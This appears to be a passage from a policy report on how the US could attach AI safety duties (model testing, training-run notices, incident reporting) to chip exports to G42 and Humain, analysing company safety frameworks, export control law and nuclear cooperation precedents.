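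In February 2025 Microsoft and G42 also launched the Responsible AI Foundation in Abu Dhabi, with the university MBZUAI as research partner. It planned to employ 15 research professors and write guidance for the energy, finance and health industries (Rose, 2025, *Abu Dhabi's G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation*). Its research includes safety methods, according to Gulf Today's *G42, Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation in the Middle East* (2025), so it might one day produce better tests for dangerous capabilities. But a research foundation can't stop a company from releasing a model, and this one would be badly placed to try because Inception, a G42 company, leads its programme.

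The partners often mean something else by "responsible". In its statement on the $15.2 billion, Microsoft (2025) describes an AI lab in Abu Dhabi that helps researchers train language models for languages spoken in Malawi, Tanzania and other African countries. This work is useful, but it is unrelated to preventing the use of AI to make bioweapons.

### What London arbitration could enforce

The assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. If G42 let a barred Chinese customer onto Azure, Microsoft could bring a claim and, if it won, ask a court in Abu Dhabi to enforce the award. Britain, the UAE and the United States all belong to the New York Convention of 1958, under which national courts must generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. So a contract between two companies can be easier to enforce than a memorandum between two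 governments, which often isn't legally binding.

Now suppose that G42 used Azure to release a powerful model without checking whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The result would depend on wording that nobody outside the deal has seen:

- If the agreement requires particular tests, Microsoft would have a simple case.
- If it requires "world-class best practices", the phrase in Microsoft's announcement, Microsoft would have to persuade the arbitrators that testing for bioweapon risk is one of them. It could point out that G42 has since promised to do such tests.
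- If it requires only compliance with responsible AI laws, Microsoft would probably lose, because G42 would have broken no law.

The specific terms that Chavez found in public reporting all concern security. Microsoft has also considered a security measure that would isolate the chips and model weights in a "vault within a vault". The remedies probably cover responsible AI on paper, since Microsoft has presented it as part of the same binding agreement, but they are much less likely to lead to a penalty for an untested model.

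Microsoft might choose not to enforce even a clear clause, because it owns part of G42, its president sits on G42's board, and it plans to spend billions more in the UAE. It still has a good reason to enforce the security terms, since it could lose its export licences if chips or computing time reached China. It would not risk those licences if G42 failed to test a model. Neither government could bring the claim in Microsoft's place, and because arbitration is usually confidential, the public might never learn of a breach.

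### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. G42 and TII, the Abu Dhabi developer of the Falcon models, were among them. No Saudi company signed, and Humain did not exist yet. Four more companies joined later.

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatory companies promised to assess their frontier models before deployment and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Each company also promised to publish its own framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. If they could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy it at all.

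That is a stronger promise than anything in the public record of the chip agreements. But the commitments are voluntary, as is the White House accord of September 2026, and there is no penalty for breaking them. Each company sets its own thresholds. The signatories agreed to "work toward information sharing" and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities, but they did not promise to report serious incidents to anyone or to give notice of large training runs.

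The commitments may not yet apply to the Gulf's own models, because they cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. G42 could probably have released K2 Think without any tests and without breaking its commitments. But a government agreement might well exempt K2 Think too, since its testing requirement would also apply only above some threshold.

Under the commitment, companies should share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies, including their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. For G42, that is the UAE government. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States to keep its chip approval after April 2027, its home government would be the US government, and American officials could ask for its test results without negotiating a new commitment.

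### G42's framework

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on February 6, 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the framework's main terms in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

G42 has set thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks. A model crosses the biological threshold if, for example, it could enable someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon.

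To find out whether a model is near a threshold, G42 first runs it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that take little effort to run, and compares its score with those of other companies' models. If the G42 model does worse than a model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below it too. For example, if a new Arabic model scores 55% on a biology benchmark and an American model that evaluators have cleared scores 60%, G42 can stop there. If the Arabic model scores 65% and no cleared model has done better, G42 has to look more closely.

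For a developer well behind the frontier, this is a sensible way to save money. But G42 would inherit any mistake in the American tests, and a benchmark can miss the skill that matters. In the closer study, G42 tries to bring out everything the model can do, using further training, software tools and careful prompting. It may also test the model in Arabic or Hindi if it is meant for those languages.

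The next step depends on four levels of safeguards. At the highest level, a model's restrictions should hold against prompts meant to bypass them, even from attackers with state support. If G42 can't reach the level that a model needs against misuse, the model's deployment "must be restricted". If it can't protect the model well enough against theft, further development "must be paused". A model that is well protected against theft but dangerous in customers' hands would therefore lead only to a restricted release, and G42 would decide how restricted.

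G42's policy is weakest on models that act outside their operators' control. G42 lists autonomous operation in its summary only as a possible future addition to its thresholds. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, carried out by agents, is a good reason to add it soon.

A Frontier AI Governance Board of four G42 employees oversees the policy. Its members are the company's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. G42 promised independent audits when it launched the framework (G42, 2025), and it also promised annual transparency reports. It has opened a public platform, the X-Risks Leaderboard, for testing models on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Publishes Frontier AI Safety Framework to Guide Responsible AI Development*. G42's summary includes sharing information about threats with industry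 partners, but no duty to tell a government about a serious incident.

G42's policy is fairly good by industry standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 company frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) and Microsoft (18%). It did best on governance, at 38%.

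The ranking warrants some caution. The researchers disclose that their employer, the non-profit SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework, and G42 also credits METR with helping. The scores measure what a company has promised in writing, not whether its tests are any good or whether it carries them out.

### Stargate UAE, Humain and the models no policy covers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would apply to a frontier model that OpenAI trained at Stargate UAE, because the policy depends on the model and the passages METR quotes make no exception for models trained abroad. The framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reached a Critical threshold, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on any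 release and can accept the remaining risk. As of October 2025, Chavez knew of no agreement for Stargate UAE like the Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement, so no contract is publicly known to hold OpenAI to its policy there.

California law may make company commitments enforceable. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law applies to developers rather than data centers, so it could well cover an OpenAI model trained in Abu Dhabi.

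The table applies the five questions to the documents discussed so far, along with Microsoft's framework for its own models.

| Document | Binding? | Public? | Names a threshold? | Can an outsider check it? | Is there a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement | Yes | No | Unknown | No, a committee of the two companies reviews compliance | Penalties and arbitration, probably for security above all |
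| Seoul commitments | No | Yes | No, each company sets its own | Partly, because anyone can see who has published a framework | No |
| G42's framework | No | Yes | Yes, for biological weapons and cyberattacks | Partly, if the promised audits and reports appear | No |
| Microsoft's framework | Only if California law applies | Yes | Yes, with risk levels from low to critical | Partly, because Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk level | Perhaps a fine in California |
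| OpenAI's framework | Partly, under California law | Yes | Yes | Partly, through published test results | Perhaps a fine in California |

The table has no row for Humain because METR did not list it among the 12 companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025. Amazon's policy would not cover the Saudi models in the AWS–Humain AI Zone, because Amazon has promised to hold back dangerous frontier models "developed by Amazon" and those models would be Humain's. A Humain model trained on Humain's own Nvidia chips would have even less connection to any published company promise.

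TII has no row either, for a different reason.

### How the signatories have kept their word

TII signed the Seoul commitments but missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one. Stelling and colleagues name TII among six that had not, along with the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The Abu Dhabi government owns TII and could tell it to publish a framework. The US government could ask for this as an easily obtained sign of how seriously the UAE takes these promises.

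The companies that did publish policies left themselves a lot of discretion. The median score in the SaferAI study was 18%. Scores were low partly because the study compared a young industry with aviation, but a company that copied the best existing policy on every point would have scored 54%, so companies could already have done better. Many of the promises contain qualifiers such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

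Some companies have broken or weakened their promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing its results. xAI's draft safety framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after releasing the model.

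Anthropic's case is more troubling because it had the highest score. Under its 2025 policy, it would pause training if a model's abilities required stronger security than it had. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why, and Anthropic made the change openly. Still, the new position is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model at all when its risks are too high.

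Competition led Anthropic to change its promise to pause. The Gulf company G42 has also promised to pause, but it has never had to choose between pausing and falling behind at the frontier, because it hasn't reached the frontier. If its chips got it there, its promise would come under the same pressure as Anthropic's, and its owners would have spent a great deal of money getting there.

Companies were also slow at first to keep their promises to let governments test models. Four large developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that, about six months later, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

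### Policies that can change quickly

Defenders of company policies can reply that the policies are meant to change in some of these ways. Nobody knew in 2024 which tests would matter in 2026, and a company can rewrite its own rules in weeks. Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 of its framework in February 2025, had reached version 3.0 by that December, and has since moved to 3.1. The US–UAE working group, by comparison, took ten months to hold its first meeting. G42 could add a threshold for autonomous agents on its own authority. Amending an agreement between governments might take months of talks, and an outdated test could stay in force long after developers had stopped learning anything from it.

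This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into an agreement, but a weaker one for leaving safety out altogether, because a company can loosen its policy as quickly as it can tighten it. Stelling and colleagues found several revisions that weakened a commitment without a clear explanation, and they point out that outsiders can't easily tell these from reasonable updates.

California's approach suggests a compromise. The company writes and updates its own framework, and the law penalises the company for not following it. Washington could do something similar when G42's approval comes up for renewal. To stay on the list, G42 would have to follow its published framework, send the results of its independent audits to CAISI, and give notice before weakening a threshold or a promise to pause. Without the notice requirement, G42 could avoid a breach by rewriting the rule first. G42 would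 find it awkward to object to the other two requirements, since it has already promised to follow the framework and have it audited.

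## Whether US export control law allows AI safety conditions

If the law allows it, BIS could renew G42's approval in April 2027 on condition that G42 follows its own safety framework. BIS controls AI chips mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress wrote the Act to control goods, software and technical knowledge that go abroad, and the Act contains nothing about testing AI models.

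The Act still gives BIS good authority to include reporting duties and limits on use in a chip licence, and a reasonable case for requiring testing. BIS's authority over cloud services is much less certain, although it claimed a good deal of it in November 2026. The president can ask a foreign government for almost any promise, but the promise does not bind the companies until it becomes law.

### What the Act is for

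The Act is in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title and opens with a statement of Congress's policy. That policy allows the government to restrict exports "only to the extent necessary" and after weighing the effect on the US economy. A restriction must either keep another country from building up its military in a way that harms US national security, or significantly further US foreign policy or international obligations.

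Congress also listed more specific purposes. Four of them could support a safety duty:

- keeping items from being used to spread weapons of mass destruction or commit terrorism
- preventing "activities undertaken specifically to cause" serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- carrying out US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights
- carrying out commitments under international agreements.

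Using a model trained on exported chips to design a pathogen clearly falls under the purpose about weapons, and deliberately using it to shut down a power grid falls under the one about infrastructure. But if an AI agent shut down the grid without instructions, nobody would have acted "specifically" to disrupt it, so BIS would probably have to defend a rule about such accidents on foreign policy grounds.

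The Act covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, which it defines as commodities, software or technology. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A chip is a commodity, and model weights are probably software or technology. The definition does not include services, so renting out time on a chip that is not moved does not obviously count as an export.

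Congress gave BIS power over some services by "United States persons", which include American citizens and companies organised under US law, wherever they are. They need a licence for activities that may support the development or use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, even if no controlled item is involved. BIS can also notify a company that a particular activity requires a licence. If tests showed that a model gave real help with pathogens, BIS could perhaps tell Microsoft that it needed a licence to host the model in Abu Dhabi. Applying this power to every untested model would be hard to justify, and it doesn't cover ordinary cyberattacks or loss of control.

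The definition of a United States person also makes it harder to reach G42's data centers through a Delaware parent company. Congress expressly covered foreign subsidiaries that American companies control in the part of the Act on foreign boycotts, but not in the part on export controls.

### Putting a duty into a licence

The U.S. Code allows the Commerce Department to attach conditions to "licenses or other authorizations" and to impose them on foreign companies as well as American ones. The department can also demand any information it needs to carry out the export control statute. Congress did not specify what subjects the conditions may cover.

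If Nvidia applied to ship another 10,000 chips to Humain, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would handle the application under its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* regulations. BIS could ask Nvidia to accept a condition that Humain give notice of any training run above 10²⁶ operations. The Defense, Energy and State departments could review the application and recommend conditions of their own. Once BIS issued the licence, Nvidia would be responsible for all its terms except those directed at somebody else. BIS should therefore address the notice duty to Humain, or Nvidia could be liable for a training run it had no way of seeing. Nvidia would have to tell Humain about the condition in writing and, if the licence required it, get a written acknowledgement.

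The application could also limit how Humain uses the chips. A licence covers only the end uses described in the application and its supporting letters, and a false statement in those documents voids the licence from the start. If the application said that Humain would use the chips to serve customers and to train models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a larger training run would fall outside the licence.

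However, these conditions stop binding the exporter and the foreign buyer once the item no longer needs a licence. Many of the conditions in G42's November 2025 licence therefore probably ended in July 2026, when BIS approved the company to receive chips without a licence. A testing duty in Humain's licence would also end as soon as BIS gave Humain similar approval.

BIS can probably use the words "other authorizations" to attach the duty to G42's place on the approved-entity list instead. G42 could object that the list exempts it from needing an authorization rather than granting it one. But BIS has already set an expiry date for the approval and can presumably set terms for renewing it.

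Congress also barred BIS from charging a fee for considering an application. If BIS made a CAISI test part of its review, it probably couldn't charge Humain for the test. It could instead require the developer to hire an independent laboratory, as it already does for chips going to China.

### Human rights as a precedent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already considers what an authorised buyer might do to people in its own country. To promote human rights abroad, its *Crime control and detection* rule requires licences to export police equipment and related technology. Before October 2020, BIS generally looked favourably on applications unless there was civil disorder in the importing country or evidence that its government might have violated human rights. Clifford Chance's *Amending the way export licenses will be granted or not* (2020) explains that BIS then began considering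 whether there was a risk that anyone would use the item to violate or abuse human rights.

The same change, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020), extended human-rights review to every licence application except those for items that BIS controls because they are in short supply. So when Humain needs a licence for chips, BIS is supposed to consider human rights as well as diversion to China. The crime-control rules don't depend on an international agreement either, and according to the Code of Federal Regulations, they may differ from other countries' controls.

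Human-rights review is a useful precedent for asking whether a buyer's AI models could cause a catastrophe, but a weaker one for making the buyer test them. Congress named human rights in the Act, whereas BIS would have to treat AI accidents as a matter of "foreign policy". Human-rights review also mainly helps BIS decide whether to allow a shipment, while a testing duty would require the buyer to keep testing for years after the chips arrived.

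### How far BIS has stretched its powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tied chip access to the continuing conduct of foreign data centers in October 2024, in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. The validated data center program had a fairly secure legal basis because operators applied for the authorization and agreed to its terms. BIS abolished the program in November 2026, so Chavez's idea of requiring very large Gulf projects to join it would now need a new rule.

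The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as well as chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a bargain in which countries and companies that accepted "safety and security mitigations" would get American chips and models. The mitigations were mainly measures to protect chips and weights from theft.

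The control on model weights would have been a convenient place for a testing duty. An American developer would have needed a licence to send a model to Abu Dhabi, and BIS could have asked for test results before deciding whether to grant it. Weights also fit the Act's definition of an item better than cloud services do. But BIS chose not to enforce the control, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

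BIS's January 2026 rule on chips for China contains another condition on models. A cloud operator must not pass weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees, and must keep military and weapons users from remotely accessing algorithms trained on the chips. This is probably the closest thing to a safety condition that BIS has put into force, because it governs what happens to a model after training. But it is a security condition, since the duty depends on who gets the model.

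The same rule also shows how broadly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reads its power to set conditions. For a given type of chip, the total computing power shipped to China can't exceed half the amount shipped to American customers, and the exporter must show that its Chinese sales won't delay American orders. BIS based the rule partly on its power to take any other action necessary to carry out the Act. If BIS can set a condition to prevent delays to American orders, a condition about bioweapon tests doesn't seem especially unusual.

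A duty to test models would be harder to schedule, because the independent laboratory checks the chips before they leave the United States and before anyone has trained a model on them. BIS would have to license the chips first and rely on the buyer to test its models later.

### The remote access rule

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 goes furthest in regulating cloud services. Exporters need a licence to knowingly supply data centers that give companies based in China and certain other countries more than 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 223 B300s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule had allowed small orders more than twice that size without a licence. The new threshold is far below what a frontier developer needs. At their rated speed, 758 H100s would take more than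 two years to complete 10²⁶ operations.

Before shipping, the exporter must find out how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight, BIS will presume the exporter knows of a prohibited use if the data center can't or won't provide enough information. The National Law Review (2026) describes such a refusal as a "red flag" that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. The two readings probably lead to the same result, since few exporters would ship chips to a data center that refused to answer.

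The duty continues after delivery. If a data center later starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer that needs authorization. The exporter must warn the data center about this requirement when it sells the chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says the rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. Data centers that already served such companies have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

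WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports all of this. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not covered, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new legislation. BIS's announcement credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split between agencies.

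BIS has a better argument than its old advice suggests. The Act defines an in-country transfer to include a change in end use, and a chip's end use arguably changes when it starts training models for a Chinese company, even if the chip stays where it is. The argument is weaker for data centers that were already serving Chinese companies when the rule took effect, because the chips' use hasn't changed. WilmerHale points out that BIS didn't identify which existing prohibition those data centers would be breaking.

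BIS could copy the rule's structure for safety by requiring a licence for chips going to any data center whose operator intends to host a run above 10²⁶ operations without giving notice. This would cover G42 despite its place on the approved-entity list because, according to Legal 500, the UAE approvals do not override controls on particular end uses. BIS already distinguishes between AI systems by what they do. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

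But the November rule applies because of the customer's links to China or another listed country. A safety rule would also apply to American or Emirati customers whom BIS trusts with the chips, so BIS would need a different justification. The November rule also repealed the control on model weights, so BIS could no longer use it to make American developers test models before sending them to the Gulf.

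### Promises by a foreign government

The president can make an executive agreement with another country without sending it to the Senate as a treaty, and he doesn't need the Act's permission to ask the UAE to regulate frontier models. Congress also told him to seek other governments' cooperation on export controls, though it meant controls like the American ones rather than AI safety laws.

BIS also has a procedure for tying such promises to a licence. If it would otherwise reject an application, it can have the State Department ask the buyer's government for assurances about how the buyer will use the items. BIS normally has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but time spent waiting for the assurances doesn't count if the departments keep to short deadlines. The US could use this procedure to ask Saudi Arabia to promise that Humain will test its models. The procedure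 was probably designed for promises about particular goods, so a promise to pass a national AI law might go beyond it.

An agreement could also strengthen BIS's authority, because one purpose of the Act is to carry out American commitments under international agreements and arrangements. If the United States and the UAE agreed to collect notices of large training runs, BIS could say it was carrying out that commitment when it required the notices in a licence. But the agreement alone would not require Microsoft to file them, and BIS would still have to stay within its powers over exports.

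The table compares the three legal routes. No court has ruled on any of these duties, so the ratings are estimates based on the text of the Act and BIS's past practice. The ratings in the last column cover only the US government's authority to seek the promise.

| Duty | Condition on the exporter or end user | Continuing duty on a data center's service | Promise by a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
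| Testing frontier models | Arguable, with the best case for biological and cyber risks | Weak, except perhaps for American operators and weapons risks | Strong |
| Notice of large training runs | Strong, because BIS can demand information about how buyers use chips | Arguable, by analogy with the November rule | Strong |
| Limits on large training runs | Strong if BIS limits the licensed end use for security reasons, arguable for safety alone | Arguable, if a larger run counts as a change of end use | Strong |
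| Reporting serious incidents | Strong for incidents on the licensed chips, arguable for incidents elsewhere | Weak, unless the incident also involves a prohibited use or user | Strong |

A licence condition looks like the best way to require notices, because BIS already collects similar information. It is also the easiest way to impose a duty on Humain, which still needs licences. BIS now presumes that it will approve chip shipments to Saudi Arabia, but it can still propose conditions.

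### The argument that BIS can act now

BIS can refuse to license Humain's chips if it thinks the shipment would endanger national security. A license that requires testing is milder than a refusal, so it would be odd if the Act allowed only the refusal. One purpose of the Act is to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and BIS has argued since 2023 that advanced models can help people make them. Tests for bioweapon risk would show whether a particular model can help people make biological weapons.

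Preventing AI accidents can count as a foreign policy goal. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents, and an AI agent that breaks into another country's health system can clearly cause a diplomatic problem. The president could formally make preventing such incidents part of US foreign policy, and BIS could then attach reporting duties to chip licences on that basis. BIS already uses export licences to promote human rights, another concern about what happens to people abroad.

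This argument is fairly persuasive for licence conditions. BIS would need to explain why a condition was necessary for the particular chips, and it could do that more easily for 35,000 GB300s than for a few hundred chips at a university.

### The argument that Congress must act first

Congress probably didn't intend to let BIS attach any condition that helped American foreign policy. With that power, BIS could make Humain adopt American labour law in return for chips. Congress told the government to use controls only as far as necessary, and to use its authority only to further all the Act's stated objectives. Those include keeping American companies competitive and limiting controls that no other country shares. A testing duty that drove customers to Chinese suppliers might work against both.

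The Supreme Court has also required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims the power to decide a question of great economic and political importance. Whether developers must test frontier models is arguably such a question, and Congress has passed no general federal law requiring such tests in the United States.

BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act makes the objection stronger for cloud services. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access and punish violations. Cloud companies have relied for nearly twenty years on the understanding that their services are not exports. Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, but by November 18 neither version had become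 law. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS's support for the bill doesn't settle whether it already has the power, because an agency can want a clearer law while believing that current law is enough. The bill might not settle the question for AI safety conditions either. Its sponsors are worried about foreign adversaries using American chips over the internet, but a safety duty would also have to cover American and Emirati customers.

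Another narrow proposal in Congress, the Cloud Security Act, was introduced in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect that a foreign adversary is misusing their services, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would not require Microsoft to report an accident involving an ordinary customer's AI agent. If Congress must act first, it would need a different bill from the ones it has been considering.

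The argument for waiting for a law is stronger for duties on cloud services than for conditions in a chip licence. A law would probably also last longer than a BIS rule. BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, and the validated data center programme lasted about two years. A Gulf government might reasonably hesitate to base its own regulations on American rules that change so often.

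### What a court could review

Most federal agencies have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and, if sued, show a court that they acted reasonably. The administrative provisions in the U.S. Code exempt BIS from nearly all of these requirements when it acts under the export control law. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, but the rule is already in force. If BIS imposed a testing duty, a company couldn't use the usual procedure to have a court strike it down as unreasonable.

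The exemption is older than the 2018 Act. The National Academies described the 1979 export control law as the only major one that shielded the Commerce Department from ordinary judicial review. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, called the exemption unnecessary and recommended repealing it. It thought Congress could design court review that would place little burden on foreign policy, but Congress kept the exemption in 2018.

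A company could still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers under the Act. Courts have traditionally heard such claims even when Congress has blocked ordinary review, but companies seldom win. Such a claim would have its best chance against a duty on a foreign cloud service, because the judge would have to decide whether renting out computing power can count as an export or transfer. It would have little chance against a notice duty that Humain had accepted in writing to get its chips.

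Because civil penalties require a hearing, an operator could also wait for BIS to fine it and then argue that the rule was invalid. That would be risky for a company that needed more chips. Humain and G42 would have the same reason not to sue, because the department they sued would decide on their next shipments. An American cloud company or chip maker is a more likely plaintiff.

If the administration based a duty on a different law, it would lose the export control exemption from taking public comments. It could then claim that the duty was part of a "foreign affairs function", which is also exempt. The State Department declared in March 2025 that all federal efforts to control international trade qualify. Trade lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to make the final decision on whether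 they do.

Before changing the export regulations, for example to add a safety rule, the president must notify one House committee and one Senate committee and explain the change. That requirement doesn't apply to a condition in a single company's licence, so BIS could add a testing duty to Humain's next licence without telling the committees, and the public might never learn of it.

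## What nuclear cooperation agreements with the same two states show

BIS can settle the terms of Humain's next chip licence in private, but American law requires a formal nuclear cooperation agreement before the US can sell Saudi Arabia a reactor. Congress sets the minimum terms for these agreements and can block them. The UAE signed one in 2009 and promised not to enrich uranium. Saudi Arabia refused to make the same promise for more than a decade, and the agreement it signed in July 2026 doesn't include one.

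Two of the proposals to trade chips for safety rules borrow openly from nuclear policy. Belfield calls for "an IAEA for AI" in the paper's title, referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* echoes Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The US nuclear agreement with the UAE makes this comparison look promising, but the one with Saudi Arabia is less encouraging.

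### What section 123 requires

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers exports of reactors, their critical parts and their fuel. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, list the guarantees that an agreement with a country without nuclear weapons must contain:

- Safeguards (inspections and accounting checks) stay on the transferred material and equipment permanently.
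- The IAEA applies safeguards to all the country's peaceful nuclear activities.
- The country uses nothing it receives for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
- The United States can demand the items back if the country explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards.
- The country passes nothing on without American consent.
- It keeps the material physically secure.
- It gets American approval before enriching or reprocessing the material.
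- It gets American approval for storing plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
- The same terms apply to anything it builds with sensitive American nuclear technology.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5%, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Reprocessing recovers plutonium, the other main bomb material, from used fuel. The Act gives the US government a veto over enriching American-supplied uranium, but it doesn't require a country to give up enrichment altogether.

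The president sends each agreement to Congress with an assessment of the risk that it will help spread nuclear weapons. Congress then has 90 days of session to review it. An agreement with all nine guarantees can take effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. If the president has waived a guarantee, the agreement takes effect only if Congress approves it, so the president needs more support in Congress to waive a guarantee.

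Goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses don't need a section 123 agreement, because the Commerce Department controls their export separately. AI chips are also dual-use goods under Commerce Department control, so their closest equivalents in nuclear trade are the goods exempt from the strict section 123 procedure.

### What the UAE gave up and what it received

In 2008, the UAE decided against enrichment and reprocessing and said it would buy its fuel on the world market. Article 7 of the 2009 agreement turned that policy into a legal obligation to the United States. According to the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), no American partner had accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type before. If the UAE seriously violates this obligation, the United States can stop cooperating, demand its exports back and end the agreement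 on 90 days' notice.

The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before Washington would license any exports. The protocol is an agreement with the IAEA that gives inspectors more information and lets them seek access to sites the government hasn't declared.

In return, the UAE got a 30-year agreement that let it import reactors and low-enriched fuel. The United States promised to "endeavor" to ensure a reliable fuel supply, and the two governments agreed to consider the UAE's lack of enrichment when deciding how much fuel it could receive. The UAE also got advance permission to send used fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing. The United States confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons.

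The UAE also put the ban on enrichment and reprocessing into its own law. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* describes the 2009 federal law, which set up a nuclear regulator as well. The UAE had no nuclear power plants to learn from, so it hired William Travers, a former senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as the regulator's first director general. It could likewise hire experienced people to regulate AI, although it would probably find far fewer who have evaluated frontier models.

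The UAE gave the main contract to build four reactors to the South Korean company KEPCO rather than an American company, and South Korea's export bank agreed to provide $10 billion in financing. So the UAE accepted Washington's terms even though it could buy reactors elsewhere.

The UAE's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that chip buyers would accept safety duties, because the UAE was giving up something it had already decided not to do. KEPCO's reactor was also based on an American design. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* notes that foreign companies' exports to Saudi Arabia might need American consent if they contain American technology. For the same reason, the UAE probably needed Washington's goodwill whoever built its reactors.

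### How Saudi Arabia got an agreement without the promise

Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on nuclear cooperation with the United States in May 2008, a month after the UAE, but took another 18 years to reach a full agreement. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the terms of the deal, writes that earlier talks stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". In 2023 the Saudi energy minister said the country wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including fuel for export.

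The deadlock ended in November 2025, during the same visit to Washington that produced the AI memorandum. The two governments declared the nuclear negotiations complete, and the White House said American companies would be the kingdom's "partners of choice", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That month the administration told Congress it would not require the Additional Protocol. The two energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, and Congress received it in August.

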